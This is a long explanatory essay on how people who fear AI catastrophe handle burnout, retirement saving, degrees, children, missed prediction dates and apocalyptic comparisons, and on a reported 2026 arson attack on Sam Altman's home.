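Work can also become a problem, because a person who believes the world will end in three years unless she helps prevent it has no obvious point at which to stop for the day. Valentine compares her position to being in a house that is slowly sinking into quicksand. Panic helps people escape a burning building, but people in the sinking house can't keep it up for decades, and they would end up just as trapped and also exhausted. A campaigner for a pause in AI development has seen the same pattern among volunteers. Some expect the effort to be over in three years, one way or the other, and drop slow, useful projects for anything that might go viral. A few become so tired that they begin to see an advantage in dying. The campaigner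 advises planning for a long struggle and living well during it, which may also be more effective, since people who burn out after a year stop contributing.

Acceptance is the hardest of these to define. The parent who wrote about her son decided that her duty was to help improve the future, not to feel all of its sadness, and that she was allowed to look away. She pointed out that people can measure the brightness of the sun with instruments without staring at it. Her approach resembles what the cancer survivors learned in the trial by Butow and colleagues, which drew on acceptance and commitment therapy. Acceptance doesn't mean agreeing that doom is certain or ceasing to care. It also suits people unsure what to believe about AI, because they don't have to settle the question before they can have a good day.

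## Savings, careers and children under a short horizon

People unsure what to believe about AI still have to decide how much to pay into a pension, whether to finish a degree, and perhaps whether to have a child. Saving, studying and having children require sacrifices now and bring most of their benefits later, so a chance of catastrophe before then should count against them.

### Risk as a discount rate

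Economists treat a chance of extinction as an addition to the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which a person values a future benefit less than a present one. To find the size of the addition, we have to turn a risk over several years into a hazard rate, the probability per year that the event happens if it hasn't happened yet. If the risk over T years is p, and the hazard is the same throughout:

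hazard rate = −ln(1 − p) / T

A 10% risk per decade is a hazard of about 1.05% a year, and a 50% risk is about 6.9%. If savings earn 4% a year after inflation, the first risk lowers the expected return to about 3% and the second to about −3%.

For example, a 35-year-old woman puts $1,000 into a fund for 30 years. At 4% it grows to about $3,240. If the risk is 10% per decade, the chance that she is there to spend it is 0.9³, or 73%, and the expected value is about $2,360. If the risk is 50% per decade, the chance is 0.5³, or 12.5%, and the expected value is about $405. (Both figures leave out the ordinary risk of dying before 65.)

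She should still save something even if her expected return is negative, because she would be in serious trouble if she survived without savings. Suppose she has a sum to divide between this year and one year of retirement, and each doubling of her spending in either year is worth the same to her. If she were certain to survive, she would save half. With a 73% chance of survival she would save 42%, and with a 12.5% chance she would save 11%.

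Assuming a constant hazard may also be wrong. Many people who worry about AI think the danger is concentrated in the years around the arrival of AGI, and that humanity will be fairly safe if it gets through them. Someone who sees a 20% risk in the next 15 years and none afterwards should value all money after that point at 80% of its usual worth, whether she retires in 2045 or 2065. Over 30 years, this is equivalent to a constant hazard of only 0.74% a year.

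### When AI changes what money is worth

Apart from the risk of death, AI could change how useful savings are to someone who survives. Savings could become worthless if a government or an AI system took people's property, or unnecessary if AI made everything the saver wanted nearly free. They could also become unusually valuable if AI did most of the work and wages collapsed, because people might then have to live on what they already owned.

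| Future | Her probability | Value of a dollar saved, if a dollar spent now is worth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 20% | 0 |
| Abundance for everyone | 20% | 0 |
| Much like today | 50% | 1 |
| Wages collapse, owners of capital do well | 10% | 5 |

The expected value is 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 5, or 1, the same as if she had never heard of AI. The 10% chance of losing her wages offsets the 40% chance that her savings will be useless. If she moved the 10% to the future much like today, the expected value would fall to 0.6 and she should save less. If she instead moved another 10% from that future to the collapse in wages, it would rise to 1.4 and she should save more. The value of 5 is a guess, and it assumes that she owns the right assets, since shares in companies that AI drives out of business won't help her.

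Elon Musk claimed in January 2026 that AI will make saving for retirement irrelevant. Business Insider asked seven experts on personal finance and AI about this, and all of them advised people to keep saving. Briefly's *Do you trust AI enough to stop saving for retirement?* gives one reason, which is that the gains from AI may not be spread evenly. The Bloomberg columnist Allison Schrager adds that people save precisely because they don't know what the future will be like.

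### What believers do

In October 2026 Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, said on a podcast by The Atlantic that he doesn't save for retirement. *Top AI Safety Researcher Says He's Stopped Saving for Retirement* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that he has an account from a job at Google but hasn't paid into it for a decade. Soares puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity within ten years at more than 50%, though he doesn't think extinction is inevitable. That probability alone wouldn't justify saving nothing, but the decision makes more sense if he also expects great abundance in the futures where people survive.

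A better-known example is *No-one in my org puts money in their pension* (Tobes, 2024), which recalls a party in London in the summer of 2022. An AI alignment researcher there said that nobody at his workplace took more than the minimum pension, because they doubted they would need it. Tobes then wondered whether to pay less into his own pension. The example is weaker than the title suggests, because the researcher's colleagues were still paying something in, and the evidence is one man's description of them, which Tobes wrote down from memory more than a year later. Several commenters said they were still saving, while another said that new models announced by Google and OpenAI that week made them regret every contribution.

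Some believers change how they save. In Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, says he avoids a 401(k), the standard American workplace retirement account, because he wants access to his money in a disaster. One commenter on Tobes's post replied that the money is less locked up than people think. Savers can often withdraw their own contributions early from some accounts, and American law protects much of the money from creditors. An employer's contribution strengthens the case for contributing. If a worker pays in $1,000, her employer adds $500 that she may keep, and she withdraws it all early with a 10% penalty, she has $1,350 before income tax instead of $1,000.

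Other people have left university. Joshua Clymer took a gap year from Columbia to work at the Center for AI Safety and told Marketplace that he didn't expect to go back. He feared extinction, but he also thought AI would replace most jobs within 20 years and saw little use in a diploma. According to Landymore's *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone*, Alice Blair, who entered MIT in 2023, left because she thought she might not live to graduate. She now works as a technical writer at the same centre as Clymer did.

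Blair's stated reason is hard to defend, because even at a 50% risk of extinction per decade, the chance of it happening during the last two years of a degree is about 13%. A stronger reason would be that those two years are worth more if she spends them trying to prevent the catastrophe. Nikola Jurković, a Harvard graduate quoted in the same article, makes a separate argument that doesn't depend on extinction. If AI will automate a student's career in six years, two more years at university use up a third of that time, compared with a twentieth of a 40-year career. Gary Marcus replied that AGI within five years was extremely unlikely.

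Anton Korinek, an economist who studies AI, and his wife Sharon told Marketplace that they weren't saving for college for their children, then aged eight and six, and were spending more on a holiday. They were planning for AI that is smarter than most humans, which they expected to make college pointless, rather than for extinction.

These cases don't show how common such choices are, because journalists look for people who have done something striking and seldom write about those who keep saving for retirement. The closest figure comes from a poll of Business Insider's newsletter readers. Briefly's *Trust AI enough to bet your retirement?* reports that of roughly 200 who replied, 6% would let AI take care of their future and about 94% would keep saving. But the respondents chose to reply, and the question was about Musk's promise of plenty, so the poll can't show what people who expect a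 catastrophe do.

A survey of believers would also need a comparison group. Fortune's *How millennials keep saving when it seems pointless* (2022) cites a study by the investment company Fidelity, done before ChatGPT was released, in which 45% of workers aged 18 to 35 saw no point in saving for retirement until things returned to normal. If a survey found that 40% of young AI safety researchers had no retirement savings, their views on AI might have little to do with it.

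### Evidence from other threats

People save and study less when they expect to die sooner. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, collect several examples. When a new treatment for AIDS reached parts of Malawi, people there saved more and spent more on education. In another study in Malawi, people who had underestimated their life expectancy invested more in crops and livestock after researchers told them they would probably live longer. Huntington's disease reduces life expectancy to around 60, and people who learned early that they carried the gene were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

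These people faced a personal risk that a doctor or researcher could explain to them and that didn't threaten their families or country in the same way. Fear of nuclear war is the closest precedent for expecting a shared catastrophe. At the end of 1983, 52% of Americans told Gallup that the chance of a world war within ten years was at least 50%. In *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, Russett and Slemrod (1992) used telephone surveys from 1990 and found that people who thought nuclear war more likely were less likely to be saving. The link remained after the researchers adjusted for many demographic, economic and psychological differences. (Chow and colleagues report this result as the opposite.) Like the studies of mood, this survey evidence can't prove that the fear came first, but it is consistent with the evidence from Malawi.

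### What interest rates suggest

If enough people saved less because they expected either extinction or great wealth, borrowers would have to offer more to attract the remaining savings, and interest rates would rise. Chow and colleagues use this to estimate what investors believe about AI. Their starting point is a standard formula, the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + g / σ

In the formula r = ρ + g/σ, r is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation), ρ is how much people discount the future, g is the growth rate of consumption, and σ measures how willing people are to move spending from one year to another. With ρ at 1%, g at 1% and σ at 1, the real rate is 2%. If AI raised growth to 30% a year, the rate would be 31%. A risk of extinction adds to ρ, so a 50% risk per decade would raise the rate from 2% to about 9%.

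Interest rates are a better guide than stock prices to whether investors expect transformative AI, because faster growth and a risk of extinction would both push rates up, whereas faster growth could raise stock prices and a risk of extinction would lower them. In January 2023 long-term real rates were low, and Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years or the markets were badly wrong. By March 2026 the 30-year real rate was 2.75%, the highest in at least 20 years but still within its normal range. In *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (Mercatus Center, 2026), Halperin said that investors therefore don't seem confident that growth will soon reach anything like 30%, but that an expectation of 5% growth would be hard to detect.

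The rate is also consistent with investors seeing a fairly large chance of extinction or abundance. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that, within 30 years, money will be useless to them because they are either dead or extremely rich. A 30-year bond is then worth 20% less to them, which raises its yearly return by only 0.74 percentage points, from 2% to about 2.75%. The match with the actual rate is a coincidence and doesn't show what investors believe, since government borrowing and efforts to control inflation also affect interest rates. But a rate of 2.75% is evidence against investors being nearly certain that AI will bring one of these outcomes, and little evidence about whether they see a 10% or 20% chance.

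The link between AI and interest rates is disputed. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that "economic growth" is not a single thing. Chow and colleagues grant that people might still want to save if growth will bring new goods they badly want, such as a treatment for ageing. Blockworks describes two papers by the economist Caleb Maresca that reach opposite conclusions. In one, people race to invest before AI takes over most work, which drives rates up. In the other, the safe interest rate falls to near zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11%.

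Investors who expect extinction also have little ability to move market prices toward their view. A trader who bets that interest rates will rise makes money only if other investors come to agree with her while there is still time to spend it. She could instead borrow heavily and spend the money now, but lenders would limit the amount, and she would be ruined if she was wrong.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) complicates the argument further. It looked at yields (the returns on bonds) for US government bonds around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. If better AI made investors expect either explosive growth or extinction, yields should have risen. They fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated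 around releases after which forecasters on Metaculus expected AGI sooner.

Under a simple version of the theory, the average release lowered investors' expected growth in consumption by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered their estimate of the yearly probability of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. The second explanation is hard to believe. If the effects lasted, 30 releases would have lowered the estimated yearly probability by about three percentage points, so investors would have had to start by expecting at least a 25% chance of an extreme outcome per decade and then reduce that estimate as AI improved.

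Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations for the fall in yields. AI may shift wealth towards people who own shares, leaving buyers of safe bonds expecting less, and rich households may save much of what they gain. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, doubt that the fall means investors have become gloomier about growth. They suggest that good news about AI improves the government's finances and so makes its debt safer. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), which builds on an earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper, finds that yields fall after releases of closed models but rise after releases of models that anyone can download. Investors appear to react to AI, but nobody can yet tell from bond prices whether they expect it to be good or bad, so low rates are a poor reason to dismiss a short timeline.

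### Choosing work that pays off in time

A project is worth less if AGI may arrive before it produces benefits. A student who starts a PhD now will finish in about 2031. The typical AI safety leader in the February 2026 survey saw a 25% chance of AGI by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2033, which suggests about a one-in-three chance by the end of 2031. If the PhD would be useless after AGI, it keeps two thirds of its expected value, so it has to be 1.5 times as good as the best alternative with immediate benefits. It would need only a small advantage under the typical LEAP expert's dates. Few five-year projects would be worth starting under the AI Futures Project's November 2026 forecasts.

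Some researchers think people should prepare for short timelines even if longer ones are more likely, because work aimed at short timelines would make more difference. Few people are working on the problem today, so each one matters more. Researchers know which companies and methods would be involved if AGI came in 2028, but can only guess about 2040. A rushed transition is also probably more dangerous, which leaves more harm to prevent, and much of what helps in 2028 should still help later. If someone thinks AGI has a 25% chance of arriving within three years, preparing for that case is the better choice if her work would do more than three times as much good there as in the other 75% of cases.

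The opposing view is that nobody knows the date well enough to plan only for an early one, so plans should suit a broad range of dates. Some of the most useful projects, such as founding a research field or training students, have little effect at first and more later. Governments and the leading companies may also have changed by 2035, so work that depends on current circumstances could be wasted.

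Suppose AGI will arrive in either two years or ten. A researcher can work alone, or spend the first two years training a colleague who will then be as productive as she is.

| | AGI in two years | AGI in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 2 years of research | 10 years of research |
| Trains a colleague first | 0 | 16 years of research |

If a year of research is worth the same whether time is short or long, she should train the colleague unless she thinks the early date is more than 75% likely. If research is worth four times as much when time is short, the threshold falls to 43%. Both sides can therefore be right about the facts and still disagree, because the choice depends on how likely the early date is and how much more research is worth when time is short. People mostly have to guess both.

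People working on AI risk can reasonably plan for different timelines. A senior engineer who can improve a company's safety tests next month has good reason to focus on short timelines, while a first-year student has little to offer by 2028 but a lot by 2035. As more people choose urgent projects, each additional person adds less, and slow work becomes more valuable. Working as though only three years remain can also lead to burnout.

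### The cost of being wrong

A 30-year-old woman who saves $6,000 a year at a real return of 4% will have about $442,000 at 65. If she saves nothing until she is 40 because she expects a catastrophe, and it doesn't happen, she will have about $250,000 instead. To catch up, she would have to save about $10,600 a year from 40 onwards. If she saves from 30 and the world ends when she is 40, she will have permanently lost the chance to spend $60,000, which is much less than the $192,000 shortfall in the first case.

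She can limit both by choosing options that are easy to undo:

| Choice | If the catastrophe doesn't come | Can she undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Saving less for a few years | A smaller pension | Mostly, by saving more later |
| Borrowing heavily to spend now | Debt, possibly bankruptcy | Only slowly |
| Taking leave from university | A later degree | Yes, if the university will have her back |
| Leaving for good | Fewer jobs open to her | Partly |
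| Moving into AI safety work | Perhaps lower pay | Often, since many of the skills are useful elsewhere |

Clymer's gap year was more cautious than it looks because it could be undone, at least until he decided not to return. Someone who puts the risk at 10% per decade has little reason to choose any option in the table that is hard to undo. Someone who puts it at 50% has more reason, but would still need to be fairly sure of the estimate, and a single report moved some of the best-known timelines by years in November 2026.

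Having a child can't be undone, and after a certain age a decision not to have one can't be reversed either. If the risk of extinction is 10% per decade, a baby born today has about an 83% chance of reaching 18 before it happens. At 50% per decade, the chance is 29%. For most of history, roughly half of all children died before adulthood, and people still had them, though they had much less choice. Parents who agree on the risk may still decide differently, because some would think a happy life of ten years was well worth living and others couldn't bear to start one that they expected to be so short.

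There seem to be no figures on how many people have decided against having children because of AI. In the 2021 climate survey by Caroline Hickman and colleagues, 39% of young people said that climate change made them hesitant to have children, but people who hesitate when young may still have children later. Fear of AI may also lead people to postpone the decision in the hope that the forecasts will become clearer.

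The older a woman is, the more a delay reduces her chance of having a child. Henri Leridon (2004) estimated that about 75% of women who start trying for a baby at 30 will conceive within a year and go on to have a live birth, compared with 66% at 35 and 44% at 40. Waiting five years to see what happens with AI would therefore lower that chance by nine percentage points for a woman of 30 and by 22 for a woman of 35.

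## When a predicted date passes

A couple who postpone having a child until the forecasts become clearer will eventually see some of the predicted dates pass. If nothing has happened by then, what they should conclude depends on what the forecaster claimed and the reasons for the claim.

### Prophecies and forecasts

A prophecy says that an event will certainly happen on a given date, so it is proved wrong if the date passes without the event. In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, announced that a great flood would strike North America on 21 December, and by the next morning anyone could see that she was wrong. A forecaster who gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving before 2028 thinks it probably won't, so reaching 2028 without AGI would not refute the forecast. Testing the forecaster would require checking their calibration over many forecasts.

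Bad forecasters can excuse a miss by pointing out that they only gave a probability. Suppose that every January a forecaster gives AGI an even chance of arriving within the year. One miss is only weak evidence against his method. But if his probabilities were right, the chance of five misses in a row would be 0.5⁵, or about 3%, so after five years people would have good reason to distrust it.

Readers can also mistake a probabilistic forecast for a definite prediction. Valentine, who wrote *Consider chilling out in 2028*, thinks most people hear a 10% chance of disaster either as "it won't happen" or as "it's certain". If so, publicising a 10% risk for 2027 may lead much of the public to expect disaster that year, and to dismiss later warnings if it doesn't come.

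### How far to update

Suppose that in December 2026 a woman gives a 50% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. (The AI Futures Project's forecasters gave between 35% and 65%.) She considers two models of AI progress equally likely. In the fast model, AI is already speeding up its own development, and the chance of arrival is 90% in 2027 and in each later year if it hasn't arrived yet. In the slow model, current systems lack something essential, and the chance is 10% a year. Her forecast for 2027 is therefore 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 50%.

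If 2027 ends without such an AI, Bayes' rule gives her new confidence in the fast model:

P(fast | no arrival) = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.1

Her forecast for 2028 is then 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%. Her median date moves from the end of 2027 to around the middle of 2033.

A colleague of hers also says 50%, but he has only one model, in which AGI's arrival depends on a breakthrough that has a 50% chance of coming in any given year. After an uneventful 2027 he has no other model to turn to, so he gives 2028 a 50% chance as well, and his median moves by only a year. To an onlooker, he always says that AGI is a year away. He has applied the rule correctly, but he was wrong to start out certain of one model.

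The size of the update also depends on how far apart the models' predictions are. If the woman's fast model had put the chance at 60% a year and her slow one at 40%, her forecast for the next year would fall only from 50% to 48% if 2027 passed without the event.

She shouldn't wait until the end of 2027 to change her mind, either. If the chance of arrival is spread evenly over the year, her original models imply that reaching the end of June without an arrival should lower her confidence in the fast model from 50% to about 37%. Test scores and company revenues would also raise or lower it.

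### *When Prophecy Fails*

Many people expect believers to become more convinced when a prediction fails, because of Martin's flood. Three psychologists, Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, wanted to know what people do when events contradict a belief for which they have made sacrifices. They predicted that believers who had each other's support would keep the belief and try harder to convert others. According to the theory of cognitive dissonance, which Festinger set out in 1957, people find it uncomfortable to hold beliefs that conflict with each other or with the facts, and winning a convert makes a shaky belief feel more secure.

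The three men and several paid observers joined Martin's group by pretending to believe. Members expected flying saucers to rescue them the day before the flood. When none came, Martin produced a message early on 21 December saying that God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light. Members who had been turning away most reporters now contacted the press themselves. *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) presents this as the burst of recruiting that its authors had predicted.

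Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, disputes nearly every part of this account, using Festinger's recently unsealed papers. The group had been recruiting for months. Charles Laughead, a doctor and Martin's most important follower, sent the prophecy to more than 50 editors and publishers in August 1954. According to *When Prophecy Fails*, apparently none of them printed it, but a magazine did in September. Before the flood was due, Laughead had already lost his job for promoting the prophecy. In their own notes, Festinger and Schachter described members "working, pounding, and forcing" to win over five visiting teenagers.

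The observers also interfered. Martin believed that Riecken had a special spiritual status, and he encouraged this belief. On the night the saucers failed to come, he mocked her first explanation and walked out. Laughead followed him. When Riecken asked for help with his doubts, Laughead said that he himself had given up too much to stop believing. Riecken then went back in and said his doubts were gone. Martin brightened and wrote the message about the cancelled flood. Another observer invented a dream about a flood, which Martin took as independent confirmation of her prophecy.

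The group soon broke up. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically. Kelly found no defence of the 1954 prophecy in 24 volumes of Martin's later teachings. Kelly also concludes that the psychologists knew their own central claims were false.

The evidence of earlier recruiting and of interference is strong enough to make the book useless as a test of its theory, because nobody can say how the group would have reacted without Riecken. Kelly's claim that members quickly gave up their beliefs is less well supported. Kelly accepts that they held on to them for several days, and found no record that Laughead or his wife ever recanted. Silence in later books could be due to embarrassment as easily as disbelief. *Did Leon Festinger commit some sort of research fraud?*, a 2025 blog post, quotes The Debrief's report that not everyone thinks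 the new evidence completely overturns the older account.

The dispute is partly about what counts as giving up a belief. Laughead suggested afterwards that perhaps "our spirits" had been lifted. Kelly treats this as backtracking, but it also fits a pattern that Melton's *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation* describes, in which a group decides that the prophecy came true invisibly. Melton's article opens with a 1985 message from Martin, under the name the psychologists gave her in their book. The message still warns of raging floods but no longer gives a date.

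### What other groups did

Later researchers mostly did not find the burst of recruiting. Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden (1962) studied a Pentecostal group whose members spent 42 days in underground shelters waiting for a nuclear war. The members came out with their faith largely intact but made no special effort to win converts. Robert Balch and colleagues (1983) followed a Baha'i group after a similar prediction failed, and found that it lost members, conviction and enthusiasm. Two studies of Jehovah's Witnesses, by Joseph Zygmunt (1970) and Richard Singelenberg (1989), found that failed predictions hurt recruiting.

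It is harder to establish whether groups usually survive. Melton thought that a failed prediction tends to strengthen them, and a 1999 review by Lorne Dawson agreed that many survive. But Kelly points out that historians can study a group much more easily if it still exists. Suppose 100 groups predict the end of the world, and 80 of them dissolve. If historians hear of all 20 survivors but only five of the others, they will conclude that 80% of groups survive when the true figure is 20%. Kelly also rechecked the five cases of survival in Melton's review. Two of the groups had fallen apart at once, one had lost many members, and the fate of another could not be verified.

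These studies give little support to the idea that people who fear AI will become more fervent if a predicted date passes uneventfully. More often, people seem to drop the failed prediction, keep the general outlook and lose some enthusiasm. AI forecasters may also differ from religious believers such as Laughead, who said he couldn't afford to doubt. In the discussion under *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a co-author of *AI 2027* said in 2025 that his timelines had lengthened by about a year, and that this had been "really nice, psychologically". Another commenter had expected superintelligence in 2035–2045, moved away from that forecast by 2018 because nothing like ChatGPT existed yet, and returned to it when ChatGPT appeared.

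### The comparison with apocalyptic religion

Critics also argue that fear of extinction by AI is an old religious story in technical language. This broader argument doesn't depend on how believers react to a missed date. The Social Science Research Council's *The AI Apocalypse* defines "millennialism" as belief in a coming transformation after which everything will be different, and "millenarianism" as the versions in which the change is violent. It finds that Jewish and Christian texts about the end of the world share a plot with stories about AI, in which a corrupt present gives way to upheaval and then to paradise.

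The resemblance extends to the believers. In both cases a small group believes that it understands what most people ignore and that it lives at the turning point of history, and it asks followers to reorganise their lives. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes that people should give predictions of an AI apocalypse less credence because they parallel Christian ones. It accepts that AI is a risk but gives climate change higher priority.

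Fear of extinction by AI also differs from millenarian belief. In millenarian stories the upheaval is usually necessary and believers are saved, whereas most people who fear extinction by AI want to prevent it, and expect to die with everyone else if they fail. Technological optimists fit the millenarian story better, since they promise a paradise. Martin's followers could only wait for the saucers, but some of those who warn about AI are building it, and outsiders can test the systems. Fear of AI also extends beyond a close-knit group. The typical AI researcher in the 2023 survey, who had no particular interest in smarter-than-human machines, gave extinction or a similar disaster a 5% chance.

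A warning's resemblance to religious prophecy is only weak evidence that it is false, because true warnings can sound apocalyptic too. Suppose that 90% of false warnings of global disaster resemble religious prophecy and 60% of true ones do. Someone who gave a warning a 10% chance of being true before noticing the resemblance should lower her estimate to about 7%. To lower it to 0.1%, she would have to think that false warnings are over 100 times as likely as true ones to resemble prophecy.

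A prediction that resembles religious prophecy can still come partly true. H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* (1914) closely follows the millenarian plot. Atomic bombs destroy the world's great cities, and the survivors found a peaceful world state. Atomic bombs did destroy two cities 31 years later, though no peaceful world state has yet been founded. Similarly, the planet has kept warming since Mary Douglas and Aaron Wildavsky compared environmentalists with religious sects in 1982.

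The record of failed predictions is a better argument. Valentine's parents remember warnings that the air would be unbreathable by the 1970s, and later warnings about overpopulation, the Y2K computer fault and the Mayan calendar. A long run of false alarms is a good reason to start out sceptical. But no one would be left to see a prediction of human extinction come true, so the record of those predictions would contain only failures whether the risks had been tiny or considerable.

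Some predicted disasters also don't happen because people act on the warning. Programmers spent years fixing the Y2K fault before 1 January 2000, so the quiet New Year doesn't prove there was no danger. Religion News Service compares a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, with the prophet Jonah. In the Bible, Jonah announces that Nineveh will fall in 40 days, the people repent, and God spares the city.

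### Valentine's proposal for 2028

In mid-2025, Valentine asked people worried about AI to agree in advance to stop and reconsider their focus on doom if 2028 arrived and the situation felt "basically like it does today". Valentine's essay compares this to a stop-loss order, an instruction to sell a share if it falls to a certain price. Investors place the order early because they may find reasons to hold on once the price drops. Valentine expected people to say in 2028 that timelines were slightly longer than they had thought but AGI was still very close.

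Valentine admits that the proposal has no precise test for failure. It is mainly about whether distress makes the danger look worse than it is, not about timelines. Valentine suspects that it does, and wants to know what people would observe in 2028 if so. The forecast in *AI 2027* might also fail because it frightened people into acting, and its readers could then claim success and carry on as before.

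Most of the replies were about the date. One commenter said that most people he knew with fairly short timelines considered 2032–2037 the most likely period, so about 80% of their predictions would still be open in 2028. Another suggested 2032 or 2034 because he expected growth in computing power to slow around 2030, and he thought a lack of dramatic progress after that would be more informative. Valentine answered that if people are avoiding a painful question, waiting ten years lets them keep avoiding it.

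A different commenter argued that if AI in 2028 is much like AI in 2025, that is evidence for longer timelines but little evidence about what superintelligence will do when it arrives. This is right, and it applies to any missed date. Someone who puts the risk of extinction this century at 20%, and learns that AGI will come in 2040 instead of 2028, should lower her estimate only as far as she thinks the extra years will make people safer. The commenter would be reassured if AI progress came to need even more computing power than the current trend suggests, or if it stayed slow despite widespread use of AI programmers. Waiting to see whether superintelligence is harmless would be dangerous, because the first clear evidence that it isn't could be the catastrophe itself.

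A further, practical objection was that someone who believes the crisis is coming should rest now and work hardest near the end, while Valentine's plan has people do the reverse. Valentine would have been glad for them to relax immediately but hadn't thought it realistic to ask.

The forecasts of late 2026 make January 2028 a better test than it was when Valentine proposed it. Lifland and colleagues now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. Their simplest extrapolation gives July or September of that year, and most of their other methods give dates between early 2027 and the middle of 2028. If no such system exists by the middle of 2028, these methods will all have been wrong, and anyone who relied on them should give much more weight to models that predict slower progress. It would be little evidence against the forecast of the typical LEAP expert, who gave 2050.

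The test could still be inconclusive for two reasons. The forecast assumes that companies won't deliberately slow down by much, although the forecasters want them to. The forecasters could prevent a later argument by saying now how large a slowdown would excuse a missed prediction. The milestone is also hard for outsiders to check, because it depends on a choice between human and AI researchers that a company may never have to make.

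Valentine's own condition will probably not be met, because the situation already differs from that of mid-2025. AI now solves nearly all of the FrontierMath problems, most of which it failed in early 2025. But this doesn't answer the question about distress. A better check would be whether people lower their estimates when the news is good, the way the *AI 2027* co-author lengthened their timelines in 2025. Sceptics could likewise commit to what they would reconsider if a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027.

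### Violence

In the best-documented attack linked to fear of AI, a 20-year-old Texas man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman on 10 April 2026. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), he then went to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to break the glass doors with a chair and said he had come to burn the building and kill anyone inside. Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026) reports no injuries.

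Police say he was carrying a document that called for killing AI executives. The document also discussed "our impending extinction", according to court papers quoted in OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). He faces federal charges over explosives and an unregistered firearm, and a state charge of attempted murder, to which he has pleaded not guilty.

The court heard in July that he has a mental health diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which generally means treatment in place of prosecution. His lawyer said he had acute psychosis at the time and was now receiving treatment, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). The defence was not seeking diversion at that stage.

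If the allegations are true, the document is good evidence that he thought he was acting to prevent extinction, but it can't show that this belief caused the attack. Psychosis often takes its themes from what a person has been reading or worrying about, and without AI he might have fixed on another target or harmed nobody. But the belief may have mattered a great deal by giving an ill man a reason and a list of people to blame.

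Nobody appears to have published a count of such attacks, but they must be very rare among people who hold the belief. In the September 2026 poll for Politico, 17% of American adults, or roughly 45 million people, called the risk that AI will destroy humanity "almost certain". Even if 100 of them had turned violent, that would be fewer than one in 400,000.
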